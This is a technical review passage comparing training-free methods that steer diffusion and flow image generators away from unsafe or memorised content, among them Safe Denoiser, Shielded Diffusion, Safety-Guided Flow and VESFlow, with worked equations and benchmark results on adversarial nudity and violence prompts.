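The implementation differs from the formula. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), which derives this method and Shielded Diffusion from a common formula, describes two changes. The implementation measures distances from the clean estimate instead of the noisy sample, and it replaces $\sigma_t$ with a fixed kernel width (the bandwidth). Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth to 1.0 and $\eta$ to 0.03 alongside Safe Latent Diffusion, 3.15 and 0.33 alongside SAFREE, and 13.15 and 0.69 for the memorised photograph. Because these values vary so widely, a developer can't expect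 one setting to suit new content.

### One step with two reference points

Suppose the unsafe "images" are the numbers 1 and 2, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$. The noisy sample is at 1, its clean estimate is 0.9, and $\eta = 0.5$. Scaling the references by $\alpha_t$ puts them at 0.8 and 1.6, so the kernel values are

$$k_1 = e^{-0.2^2/0.72} = 0.946, \qquad k_2 = e^{-0.6^2/0.72} = 0.607.$$

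The first reference is closer and gets more weight. The unsafe estimate is $(0.946 \cdot 1 + 0.607 \cdot 2)/1.553 = 1.39$, and the average kernel value is 0.776. The corrected estimate is

$$0.9 + 0.5 \cdot 0.776 \cdot (0.9 - 1.39) = 0.71.$$

The sampler then takes its usual step, using 0.71 in place of 0.9. For a noisy sample at −1 with a clean estimate of −1, the average kernel value is only 0.006, and the estimate moves by about 0.006.

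### Shielded Diffusion

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, use a simpler rule, which they call sparse repellency. They surround each protected image $z$ with a ball of radius $r_s$, called a shield. While the clean estimate is outside every shield, the method does nothing. If the estimate is inside a shield, at distance $d < r_s$ from the protected image, the method adds

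$$\left(\frac{r_s}{d} - 1\right)(\hat x_0 - z).$$

This correction has length $r_s - d$, so it moves the estimate to the edge of the shield. In the example above, with a radius of 0.5, the estimate 0.9 is 0.1 from the first reference, so it moves to 0.5. The second reference is 1.1 away, so it has no effect.

The method repeats this check at every step. At the last step the clean estimate is the finished sample, so no sample can end inside a shield if the shields do not overlap. With a radius of 0.7, the shields around 1 and 2 do overlap. They push an estimate of 1.5 by 0.2 in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel and the estimate stays inside both shields. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge this gap but did not see it cause problems in practice. Safe Denoiser has the same weakness, since its push is zero whenever the clean estimate equals the weighted average of the unsafe images.

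### A hard boundary or a smooth weight

The two rules differ most when the clean estimate is close to a protected image. The table shows the estimate's distance from a single reference before and after one correction. Shielded Diffusion uses a radius of 1, and Safe Denoiser uses its fixed-width kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5 and $\eta = 1$.

| Distance before | After Shielded Diffusion | After Safe Denoiser |
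|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shielded Diffusion pushes hardest on near-copies of the example images, whereas Safe Denoiser barely moves them because the difference $\hat x_0 - \hat x_-$ is almost zero. In the exact theorem, the odds can grow without limit and compensate for this small difference, but the average kernel value used in their place never exceeds 1. A larger $\eta$ strengthens the push on near-copies, but it also moves samples that were already far enough away.

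Kirchhof and colleagues tried a smooth Gaussian weight in preliminary experiments but struggled to tune it, because the right scale depends on the unknown probability of the protected images under the model. The weight also never reaches exactly zero. Safe Denoiser has the same difficulty in choosing $\eta$, but its threshold allows the weight to be exactly zero.

The hard boundary guarantees a distance from the example images, but Kim and colleagues object that it does not guarantee samples from the safe distribution. Their own theorem guarantees this only with the exact weight, which their algorithm doesn't compute. *Wildfire Spread Scenarios* (2026) reports that Shielded Diffusion can also reduce image quality if it acts throughout sampling, and therefore applies it only at high noise levels.

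### Safe Denoiser's results

Adding Safe Denoiser to Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the attack success rate of adversarial nudity prompts from 48.1% to 35.4% on Ring-A-Bell and from 62.9% to 52.6% on UnlearnDiff. On harmless captions, the FID hardly changed (from 36.5 to 36.6) and the CLIP score fell slightly, from 29.3 to 29.1.

Used alone on 10,000 CoPro prompts, it reduced the average probability of inappropriate content from 0.223 to 0.187. The probability fell in all seven categories, most for self-harm (from 0.319 to 0.209) and least for hate (from 0.154 to 0.148). The CLIP score fell from 29.8 to 29.2. Kim and colleagues report no error bars, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

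A later paper, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), reports less favourable results. With a vision-language model as the judge, adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE slightly lowered the share of acceptable images on MMA-Diffusion, from 75.4% to 73.5%, but raised the average over seven harmful categories from 54.5% to 57.6%. This judge also rejects images that have lost the requested content, which NudeNet would count as safe. The paper proposes a competing method, so its results need independent confirmation too.

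To test the effect on harmless content without using text, Kim and colleagues repelled a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes from validation photographs of Chihuahuas. They then generated 50 images for each class and labeled them with a classifier.

| Method | Chihuahuas when requested | Correct images for the other 999 classes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repulsion | 68% | 76% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
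| Shielded Diffusion | 0% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Safe Denoiser | 0% | 14% | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Both methods removed the Chihuahuas but overcorrected severely, ruining most of the other classes, few of which are dogs. Kim and colleagues' claim that their method excels on those classes is true only in comparison with Shielded Diffusion. The main text reports only precision and recall for the other classes, and these fell much less, so they don't reflect most of the damage. However, the settings differed from those in the text-to-image tests, where harmless captions showed no comparable damage.

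The test is also a poor guide to Shielded Diffusion, because the researchers set its radius to 300 and multiplied its push by 0.01. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, a shield of that radius covers any image whose values differ from the protected image's by up to 0.68 (root mean square), about a third of the full range. It could therefore contain many unrelated photographs. The small multiplier also means that the push no longer restores the full distance.

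### Shielding 1.2 million images

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested their method on a task that suits it better, avoiding copies of training images. They generated 50,000 images with EDMv2, an ImageNet model, and set a radius of 60 around each of the 1.2 million training images. On inspection, generated images within this distance of a training image were near copies of it.

Comparing every clean estimate with every training image would be too slow. A search index divides the images into about 1,100 cells of similar pictures, and the method searches only the cells nearest to the current estimate. Searching more cells finds more of the shields but takes longer:

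| Cells searched | Images inside a shield | Precision | Recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repulsion | 7.60% | 0.792 | 0.242 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1.08% | 0.792 | 0.181 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.777 | 0.162 | 7.79 |
| 10 | 0.16% | 0.768 | 0.160 | 13.54 |

The number of near-copies fell from about 3,800 to about 80. Precision barely changed, so the new images still looked like real ones. Recall fell by a third, partly because some of the validation images used to measure it lie inside the shields.

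The method can also make images more varied by treating those already generated for a prompt as protected. Kirchhof and colleagues tested this on 5,000 captions, each with several matching photographs. With Latent Diffusion, recall rose from 0.236 to 0.289 while the FID stayed at about 9.5. With Stable Diffusion 3, recall rose from 0.379 to 0.483, but precision fell from 0.313 to 0.211 and the FID worsened from 20.1 to 35.2. The loss of quality is therefore not as small for every model and radius as it was in the ImageNet test.

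### How much a set of images covers

A few example images can cover a single painting or photograph almost completely, but no set of examples covers every form of a concept such as nudity. Neither method learns what its examples have in common. Safe Denoiser averages the unsafe images, but one image often dominates the average. At a bandwidth of 3.15, an image at distance 20 gets about 84,000 times the weight of one at distance 25. At 13.15, the bandwidth used for the memorised photograph, the ratio is only 1.9, so several images contribute.

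Repelling from example images has limits when the category to avoid is broad. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 pictures of women to try to stop a face model from generating women. The share of women fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%, although the FID against photographs of men improved from 109 to 97. Shielded Diffusion lowered the share slightly further, to 53.1%, but its images were visibly worse and its FID rose to 131. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which adapts Kim and colleagues' method to text, explicitly assumes that the safe data greatly outnumber the unsafe data. The face experiment does not meet this assumption.

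To handle broad concepts, Kil and colleagues divide each one into narrower groups, such as "naked body" and "sexual acts" within sexual content. Each group has unsafe phrases, example images and a safe alternative. The method uses the phrases and images together to locate the unsafe region of the picture, then uses the text to push that region away from the unsafe phrases and toward the safe alternative.

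On seven categories of harmful prompts, this method produced acceptable images 73.6% of the time. When Kil and colleagues averaged the groups into one concept, the rate fell to 67.6%. When they kept the groups but removed the example images, it was 65.0%. The example images helped most for self-harm (58.3% with them, 35.0% without) but did not help for harassment (63.3% with them, 65.0% without). Each category had only 60 prompts, so a few points amount to two or three images.

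### What distance measures

Both methods also depend on how they measure the distance between images. Kirchhof and colleagues found that images with similar colours and composition lie close together in the compressed space where most of these models work. A recoloured or mirrored copy of a protected picture could therefore lie outside its shield, and a different picture with the same layout could lie inside it. They suggest measuring distance in the feature space of an image-recognition network instead, but did not test this.

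A sampler can also move away from other images in unwanted ways. When Kirchhof and colleagues used their method to increase variety, the number of images with a stock-photo watermark rose from 62 to 105 out of 1,600 with one model and from 79 to 98 out of 800 with another, though the second increase could be chance. A watermark makes an image differ from its neighbours, so adding one is an easy way to leave a shield.

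### The cost of a larger set

Small sets of example images add almost nothing to the sampling time. With 515 images, Safe Denoiser took 3.20 seconds per image instead of 3.18, and with 3,000 images it added 0.07 seconds to SAFREE's 4.22. Neither method runs the network again for the examples. With a million images, searching them takes most of the time.

At that scale, a developer could discard any finished image that falls inside a shield and generate another. Kirchhof and colleagues reject this as wasteful, but their ImageNet figures suggest it would be faster than repulsion. If 7.6% of images fail, each accepted image takes 1.08 attempts on average. Even with a ten-cell search after each attempt, that takes about 3 seconds, compared with 13.5 seconds for repulsion with the same search. Repulsion is more useful when most attempts would fail, as with a prompt that makes the model reproduce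 a memorised photograph almost every time.

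## At which steps to repel, and what few-step models change

Safe Denoiser repels only during roughly the first 11 of 50 steps, while Safe Latent Diffusion's weak preset starts repelling only after 15 steps. Two papers that studied the timing directly also disagree. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a negative prompt does little until the image contains something to remove, and advises against using one from the start. *Safety-Guided Flow* (ICLR 2026) concludes that repulsion works best in the earliest steps.

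### Why a negative prompt acts late

Ban and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps and the replacement form of contrastive guidance. They examined cross-attention maps, which show how strongly the network links each prompt word to each region of the image. When "glasses" was in the positive prompt, the attention for that word settled on a woman's face within the first four steps. When the word was in the negative prompt, its attention reached the face only at the eighth step.

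They attribute the delay to how guidance combines the two prompts. The network uses the same noisy image to make a separate prediction for each prompt, and the predictions interact only when one is subtracted from the other. The negative prompt "glasses" doesn't mention a woman, so the network can't put the glasses in the right place until the positive prompt has produced a face.

To measure the delay, they divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related positive word, such as "woman" for "glasses". They averaged this ratio over ten starting noises for a set of ten prompt pairs. For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked at step 5 and then fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives, it started below 1 and levelled off around step 10, since an adjective such as "rusty" can only take effect once the coin it describes has formed.

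Ban and colleagues propose that subtracting the negative prediction deletes an object by cancellation, once the negative and positive predictions contain the object in the same place. In one example, attention reached the position of a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant vanished. In another, attention reached the right corner only at step 8, when the object was almost complete, and only fine details changed. These two examples fit the explanation but don't rule out other causes.

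### A push that produces what it should prevent

Pushing away from a concept only in the early steps can also make it appear. When Ban and colleagues applied the negative prompt "glasses" for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in the finished picture. They did not appear without a negative prompt, or when it was applied for longer. The researchers call this reverse activation.

Their explanation is that subtracting the outline of a tower from a plain sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding it would. The model treats the mark as the beginning of a tower, so its prediction under the positive prompt shifts toward completing one. The subtraction cancels this shift while the negative prompt is active. If the negative prompt stops too soon, the shift is no longer cancelled and the tower appears.

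They tested the first half of this explanation on five prompt pairs with ten starting noises each. As predicted, the negative prompt increased the component of the positive prediction in the direction of the negative one. For the second half, they found that successive noise predictions were up to 99.5% similar during the first 25 steps. This similarity is weak evidence, because a noise prediction mostly reflects the noise still in the sample, which changes little between steps whatever the image shows.

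Reverse activation matters for safety because it arises from repelling early and then stopping, which is the schedule *Safety-Guided Flow* recommends. Ban and colleagues show two examples of it but do not report how often it happens.

### Repelling from step 5 to step 15

Ban and colleagues then varied the step at which the negative prompt started and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove an object. For one prompt pair, it needed about ten steps when it started at step 1, but only about four when it started at step 6. Removal was complete near step 10 in both cases, so applying the negative prompt during the first five steps seems to have contributed almost nothing. The negative prompt no longer removed the object when it started after step 11.

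They repelled at steps 5 to 15 by default and compared this with repelling at every step. The prompts were 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five starting noises per caption. They used GPT-4V to list the objects in the original images, then named an object to remove in the negative prompt.

| Judge | Object removed, all steps | Object removed, steps 5–15 | Steps 5–15 closer to the original image |
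|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| People | 80.4% | 65.1% | 88.5% |

(The paper's caption labels the two removal columns the other way round, but the ratio it gives between them is correct only with the labels used here.) The shorter window therefore preserves the picture much better but removes the object less often, which suits an image editor but not a safety filter.

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* gives indirect support for waiting before repelling. The method adds a concept to the negative prompt only after a vision-language model detects it in the estimate of the clean image. Applying the final list of concepts from the first step onward, with the same starting noise, produced less creative images. The experiment aimed at novelty, so it is weak evidence of how reliably waiting removes unwanted content.

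### The energy behind Safety-Guided Flow

In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim and colleagues repel from example images instead of text. They define an energy that rises as the clean estimate moves away from the unsafe images, and they push the estimate uphill. The energy is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points that depends only on the similarities of pairs. Here one set contains only the current clean estimate $\hat x_0$, and the other contains the $N$ unsafe images $x^{(n)}$. With a Gaussian kernel $k$ of width $b$, the energy is

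$$E(\hat x_0) = \text{constant} - \frac{2}{N}\sum_n k(\hat x_0, x^{(n)}), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2b^2}.$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla E = \frac{2}{b^2}\,\bar k\,(\hat x_0 - \hat x_-),$$

where $\bar k$ is the average kernel value and $\hat x_-$ the kernel-weighted average of the unsafe images. At a fixed width, adding $\lambda\nabla E$ to the clean estimate is the same as Safe Denoiser's correction with $\eta = 2\lambda/b^2$. The link with Shielded Diffusion is looser, since the two methods' pushes have equal strength only at one chosen distance.

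The practical difference from Safe Denoiser is that the kernel width adapts to the sample. The published code sets the width so that the kernel equals 0.05 at the typical distance of the sample's near neighbours among the unsafe images. If all these images are at distance $d$, the gradient has length $0.6/d$. With a fixed width, the push would fade exponentially with distance, but here it fades only in inverse proportion. The choice of time window therefore matters more, because the push never effectively vanishes on its own.

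### The control-barrier argument

The argument for an early window comes from robotics, where engineers use control barrier functions to keep machines away from obstacles. A barrier function $h(x)$ is positive for safe samples and negative for unsafe ones. Let $s$ run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, and let the sample follow

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = f(s,x) + \beta(s)\,\nabla E(x),$$

where $f$ is the model's own motion and $\beta$ the strength of repulsion. Kim and colleagues make two assumptions about samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Repulsion of unit strength raises $h$ at a rate of at least $\mu$, and the model's own motion changes $h$ at a rate of at most $L|h|$. From these they derive

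$$\frac{dh}{ds} \ge L\,h + \mu\,\beta(s).$$

For constant $L$, solving this up to a deadline $s_c$ gives

$$h(s_c) \ge e^{L s_c}\,h(0) + \mu\int_0^{s_c} e^{L(s_c-u)}\,\beta(u)\,du.$$

The exponential inside the integral gives early pushes more weight. With $L = 2$ and $s_c = 1$, a push at the start counts 7.4 times as much as the same push at the end. If the model keeps moving a sample further into the unsafe region, a small early correction replaces a large later one.

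However, the proof has a gap, because the second assumption implies the inequality only while $h$ is negative. Once $h$ is positive, the assumption guarantees only $dh/ds \ge -L\,h + \mu\beta$, since the model's motion may carry the sample back toward the boundary. The exponent then changes sign, and late pushes count most. A sample that starts unsafe must pass through this region to reach the theorem's safety margin, so the theorem does not establish that pushing earlier is better along the whole path.

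Kim and colleagues justify switching repulsion off after the deadline by assuming that the unguided model never moves a safe sample back into the unsafe region. Something like this does happen in reverse activation, although the repulsion there comes from a text prompt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs require the kernel's push to line up with an ideal barrier, and that their theory does not cover text models whose updates grow larger toward the end.

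### Tests of the early window

With the 515 unsafe images that Safe Denoiser used, Safety-Guided Flow blocked more nudity attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 30.7 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 30.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 29.1 |
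| Safe Latent Diffusion with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 28.1 |

These results don't isolate the effect of timing. Safety-Guided Flow repelled during the first 40% of the noise schedule and Safe Denoiser during the first 22%, but they also used different kernel widths.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues kept SAFREE active throughout and varied only the repulsion schedule. They lengthened the repulsion window at constant strength, lengthened it while keeping the total push constant, and moved a window of fixed length to later steps. On all three attack sets, the fewest attacks succeeded when repulsion covered only the first 20% or 40% of the sampling schedule. This is surprising at constant strength, where a longer window only adds repulsion. In some of their examples, nudity reappeared as the window grew. They suggest that prolonged repulsion destabilises sampling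 and can leave samples in the unsafe region.

Their test of memorisation gave a different result. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small set of photographs until it copied them, and then repelled it from those photographs. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images:

| Repulsion active for | Similarity to training images | FID |
|---|---|---|
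| No steps | 0.437 | 41.2 |
| First 20% of the schedule | 0.338 | 32.4 |
| First 40% | 0.328 | 35.7 |
| First 60% | 0.334 | 37.0 |
| First 80% | 0.324 | 40.4 |
| First 95% | 0.317 | 43.1 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.328 for stopping early, which the paper's settings define as after the first 20% of the schedule.) Most of the reduction came from that first fifth, but the longest window prevented copying best, while the shortest gave the best images. Ban and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which repelling at every step removed more objects and a shorter window preserved more of the picture.

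Stopping early also gave better image quality when Kim and colleagues used repulsion to make Stable Diffusion 3's images more varied. With the stronger of two settings, the FID (lower is better) was 29.8 without repulsion, 31.8 when repulsion stopped after 22% of the schedule, and 36.8 when it continued to the end. The Vendi score, which measures variety, rose from 2.88 without repulsion to almost the same level in both cases (3.08 with the early stop and 3.13 with the full schedule).

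### How much the two findings conflict

The recommended windows overlap more than the conclusions suggest. If the steps are evenly spaced, the first 40% of the schedule is steps 1 to 12 of a 30-step run, while Ban and colleagues recommend steps 5 to 15. Both papers find little use for repulsion in the second half of sampling, but they disagree about roughly the first four steps.

Much of this disagreement probably arises because the methods use different sources of repulsion. A negative prompt such as "glasses" relies on the network to find the object in the noisy image, which it can't do until the object has begun to form. Safety-Guided Flow instead measures distances to example images, so it doesn't need a recognisable object. Distances between compressed images depend heavily on colour and composition, which the sampler settles early. Example images can therefore push a sample toward a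 different layout from the first step.

The tasks differ too. Ban and colleagues wanted to remove one harmless object and keep the rest of the picture, so any early change to the layout counted against the method. Kim and colleagues wanted to stop adversarial prompts from producing nudity, so even a completely different picture counted as a success if NudeNet detected no nudity in it. Kim and colleagues' schedule experiment also used SAFREE to filter the prompt. SAFREE acts mainly in the first steps, so the best window for repulsion alone could be different.

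Nobody has yet compared repulsion from example images with repulsion from negative prompts on the same prompts with the same measure. For now, the safest reading is that example images can repel from the start, while a negative prompt needs to stay active until the unwanted object would have formed, about a third of the way through Ban and colleagues' runs. Starting a negative prompt early wastes effort and may disturb the layout, but stopping it early is worse because the unwanted object can then appear.

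### Learning when to push

A fixed window repels at the same steps for every image. Dynamic Negative Guidance instead adjusts its weight by a formula, and Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose the weight while the image model stays frozen. The network sets the weight at every fifth step of 50 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, and at every fourth step of 28 on Stable Diffusion 3.

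The direction of the push comes from two differences, $a_p = \hat\epsilon_p - \hat\epsilon_0$ for the user's prompt and $a_- = \hat\epsilon_- - \hat\epsilon_0$ for the unsafe one. The method keeps only the elements in which both differences have the same sign and the unsafe one is at least 0.05 in size. For each of these elements, it takes the value that is smaller in size. For $a_p = (0.8, 0.6, -0.2)$ and $a_- = (0.5, -0.4, -0.3)$, the direction is $(0.5, 0, -0.2)$. The sampler subtracts this direction, multiplied by a fixed scale and by the policy's choice between 0 and 1. As in Concept Removal Guidance, the push is strong when the user's prompt points toward unsafe content and absent when the two directions have nothing in common.

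The policy receives summary statistics of the latent and the noise prediction, along with an estimate of how unsafe the current clean estimate is. It also has a memory of earlier steps. Training rewards the policy for lowering the unsafe score and penalizes it for strong pushes and for departing from the unguided path. A final reward depends on the finished image's safety, attractiveness and match to the prompt.

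The gains over SAFREE were small. On ordinary I2P prompts, the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 41% without a safeguard and 21% with either SAFREE or the policy. On adversarial versions of the prompts, it was 49% without a safeguard, 20% with SAFREE and 17% with the policy. On Stable Diffusion 3, the adversarial figures were 52%, 23% and 19%. The detectors used to measure these shares were also used to train the policy, but Han and Lee ran a further check with Q16, which was not used in training.

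Replacing the learned strength with a constant 0.5 worsened the FID from 15.8 to 17.2 and raised a worst-case measure of unsafe content from 0.68 to 0.76. The paper concludes that adaptive strength is strictly better than uniform strength. But the ablation included only one constant and no simple schedule, such as a strong push early and a weak one later.

Another of their experiments says more about timing. Sampling began with a safe prompt. Partway through, the researchers switched to an unsafe prompt for the same scene and slightly altered the latent to make the final image less safe. The table gives the share of unsafe images:

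| Steps left after the switch | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | SAFREE | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 60% | 51% | 62% | 28% |
| 25 of 50 | 72% | 58% | 68% | 33% |
| 15 of 50 | 65% | 61% | 63% | 48% |

An attacker who can alter the latent could probably also switch off the policy, so the threat is unusual. Still, the last row shows that unsafe content can enter an image with only 15 steps left, after a safeguard limited to the early steps has ended. It also shows that late correction works less well, even when the policy reacts to what it detects.

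The policy can't act earlier on better information, because by the time the clean estimate reliably shows what the image will contain, most of the opportunity to change it has gone. Han and Lee found that the CLIP feature similarity between the clean estimate and the finished image passed 0.90 only with about 15 of 50 steps left.

### Why few-step models leave less room

Models that generate an image in one to eight steps make this problem worse. In a 50-step run, many small pushes add up, and the model makes each new prediction from a sample that already reflects the earlier pushes. Moving a sample equally far in 4 steps requires pushes 12.5 times as large. The sampler can't recompute the direction partway through a push, and it has few steps left to turn a distorted sample back into a plausible image.

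Time windows also work poorly in few-step models. If four steps start at $t = 1$, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, a window covering the first 20% of the schedule contains at most the first step. Choi and Yoon report that Safety-Guided Flow had almost no effect on a four-step model when restricted to its original window, so they applied it at every step.

They tested it on FLUX.1-lite with eight steps and on a MeanFlow model with four. An ordinary flow model predicts the velocity at one instant, whereas a MeanFlow model predicts the average velocity over an interval, which allows longer steps. On FLUX, Safety-Guided Flow raised the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 64.6% to 72.2%. One likely cause is that its implementation adds fresh noise after each correction, and a short run has too few steps to remove it. The rate was 81.0% with more noise and 60.8% with none, slightly below the unguarded model's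 64.6%.

Filtering the prompt avoids the problem of short runs, but removing a few tokens no longer removes the concept on FLUX. Its language model, T5, spreads the meaning of a prompt across all the tokens. On FLUX, SAFREE left the Ring-A-Bell rate at 64.6% and lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 0.260 to 0.245. On MeanFlow, it cut the attack rate from 70.9% to 57.0%.

### VESFlow: editing the velocity

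VESFlow, Choi and Yoon's own method, changes the velocity itself. Its target is the safe-conditional velocity, the average velocity over only those paths that match the user's prompt and end in a safe image. By Bayes' rule and the relation between score and velocity, the required change is

$$\Delta v = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\text{safe} \mid x_t, c),$$

where $c$ is the user's prompt. This is classifier guidance toward the safe class. With exact quantities and a weight of 1, it has the same target as Dynamic Negative Guidance. It needs no unsafe prompt and no example images during sampling.

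The probability of safety comes from a detector $g$, which gives the probability that a finished image is unsafe. The exact probability for a noisy sample is the average of $g$ over all the images it could become. VESFlow instead applies $g$ once, to the clean estimate $\hat x_0$, and obtains

$$\Delta v \approx \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1-g(\hat x_0)}.$$

If half the possible images are clearly unsafe and half clearly safe, the correct probability is 0.5, but the detector receives a blurred average of the two and could return almost any value. Choi and Yoon acknowledge that the error grows when the detector is highly nonlinear. The factor $1/(1-g)$ grows from 2 at $g = 0.5$ to 10 at $g = 0.9$, so the push strengthens as the danger rises. If the detector rates the estimate as almost certainly safe, its gradient is close to zero and so is the push.

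The exact correction doesn't share the time factor's growth near pure noise. Since $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v$, the exact change in velocity is

$$\Delta v = -\frac{\hat x_+ - \hat x_0}{t},$$

where $\hat x_+$ is the clean estimate for safe images only. This stays finite at $t = 1$. In the exact formula, the gradient with respect to $x_t$ shrinks near pure noise and offsets the growing factor. VESFlow takes the gradient with respect to the clean estimate instead, which saves a pass back through the image model but loses this balance. It therefore needs a cap, which replaces the factor with

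$$\frac{t}{1-\min(t_{\max},t)+0.01}.$$

In a four-step run with evenly spaced steps and $t_{\max} = 0.99$, the factors are 50, 2.9, 0.98 and 0.33, so the first step accounts for 92% of the total. With $t_{\max} = 0.95$, the first step's factor drops to 16.7, which is 80% of the total.

For MeanFlow, the correction should be an average over each interval. Choi and Yoon instead use its value at the noisy end, assuming that it changes slowly. But the time factor in the correction changes quickly. It averages 1.8 between $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.5$, but is 3 at the noisy end. The extension is best seen as a workable approximation, and the developer has to tune its strength.

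### Results on unsafe and harmless prompts

Choi and Yoon guided the model with one nudity detector and evaluated it with another, NudeNet. For violence, they trained their own detector and evaluated with Q16. The table also includes Differential Vector Erasure, which steers the velocity from the unwanted concept toward an anchor such as "dressed" or "peaceful".

| Model | Method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
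|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, 8 steps | No safeguard | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% |
| | Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% |
| | Differential Vector Erasure | 29.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| | VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% |
| MeanFlow, 4 steps | No safeguard | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% |
| | Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% |
| | Differential Vector Erasure | 57.0% | 33.1% | 68.8% |
| | VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% |

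VESFlow did best on nudity in every column, but not on violence. On FLUX, Differential Vector Erasure had a much lower violence rate than VESFlow, partly because it dropped the requested content. For a prompt about a man with a gun on the subway, it produced an unrelated outdoor scene, while VESFlow kept the subject and setting. On MeanFlow, two methods that retrain the model had slightly lower violence rates (46.0% and 48.4%) than VESFlow.

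Images from harmless captions were almost unchanged. On FLUX, the CLIP score stayed at 0.260 and the FID moved from 62.3 to 62.1. Much of this is due to a filter that compares the prompt's CLIP text embedding with those of unsafe words and does not change the velocity if the similarity is below 0.3. Without the filter, the CLIP score was 0.257 and the FID 63.6 at the main setting, and 0.253 and 67.5 at three times the strength. The filter did not weaken the defence at a threshold of 0.3, but raising it to 0.5 let 54.4% of Ring-A-Bell attacks through.

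Most of VESFlow's effect on FLUX came from the opening step. Skipping that step raised the Ring-A-Bell rate from 26.6% to 58.2%, close to the unguarded 64.6%. Choi and Yoon take this as support for early repulsion, but the support is weak because the capped factor concentrates the push in the opening step, so skipping it removes most of the correction.

VESFlow adds little time on harmless prompts. FLUX took 0.95 seconds per image without a safeguard, 0.96 with VESFlow when the filter skipped the edit, and 2.16 when the edit was applied. But each concept needs its own detector, so a nudity detector does not prevent violent images. Choi and Yoon tested only models from the FLUX family, and they make no claim about self-harm, hate symbols or copyrighted content.

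### Contrast inside the network

In a few-step model, the positive and negative predictions can differ so much that extrapolating from one past the other ruins the image. Normalized Attention Guidance (NeurIPS 2025) keeps the negative prompt but contrasts the outputs of the attention layers, where the text enters the network, instead of the finished predictions.

Let $z_+$ and $z_-$ be a layer's attention features under the positive and negative prompts. The method first extrapolates:

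$$\tilde z = z_+ + \phi\,(z_+ - z_-).$$

It then divides the sum of absolute values of $\tilde z$ by that of $z_+$. If this ratio exceeds a limit, the method scales $\tilde z$ down until the ratio equals the limit. Finally, it blends the result with $z_+$.

For example, let $z_+ = (2,1)$, $z_- = (1,2)$ and $\phi = 4$. Extrapolation gives $(6,-3)$, which is three times the size of $z_+$. Limiting the size to 2.5 times that of $z_+$ reduces this to $(5,-2.5)$, and blending one quarter of the result with three quarters of $z_+$ gives $(2.75, 0.125)$. The features have moved away from the negative prompt but stay within a range that the later layers can handle. Without the limit and the blend, the push would always grow in proportion to the difference between the prompts.

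This design also addresses the delay that Ban and colleagues observed. They suggested letting the positive and negative prompts interact more while the network computes its prediction, since ordinary guidance combines them only afterwards. In Normalized Attention Guidance, each contrast feeds into the layers that follow, so the negative prompt can influence the prediction several times within one step. However, the limit on the size of the push does not depend on how likely the image is to be unsafe. The paper's evaluation concentrates on image quality and prompt match. The method is therefore a promising way to restore negative prompts in few-step models, but it has not yet been tested as a defence against adversarial prompts.
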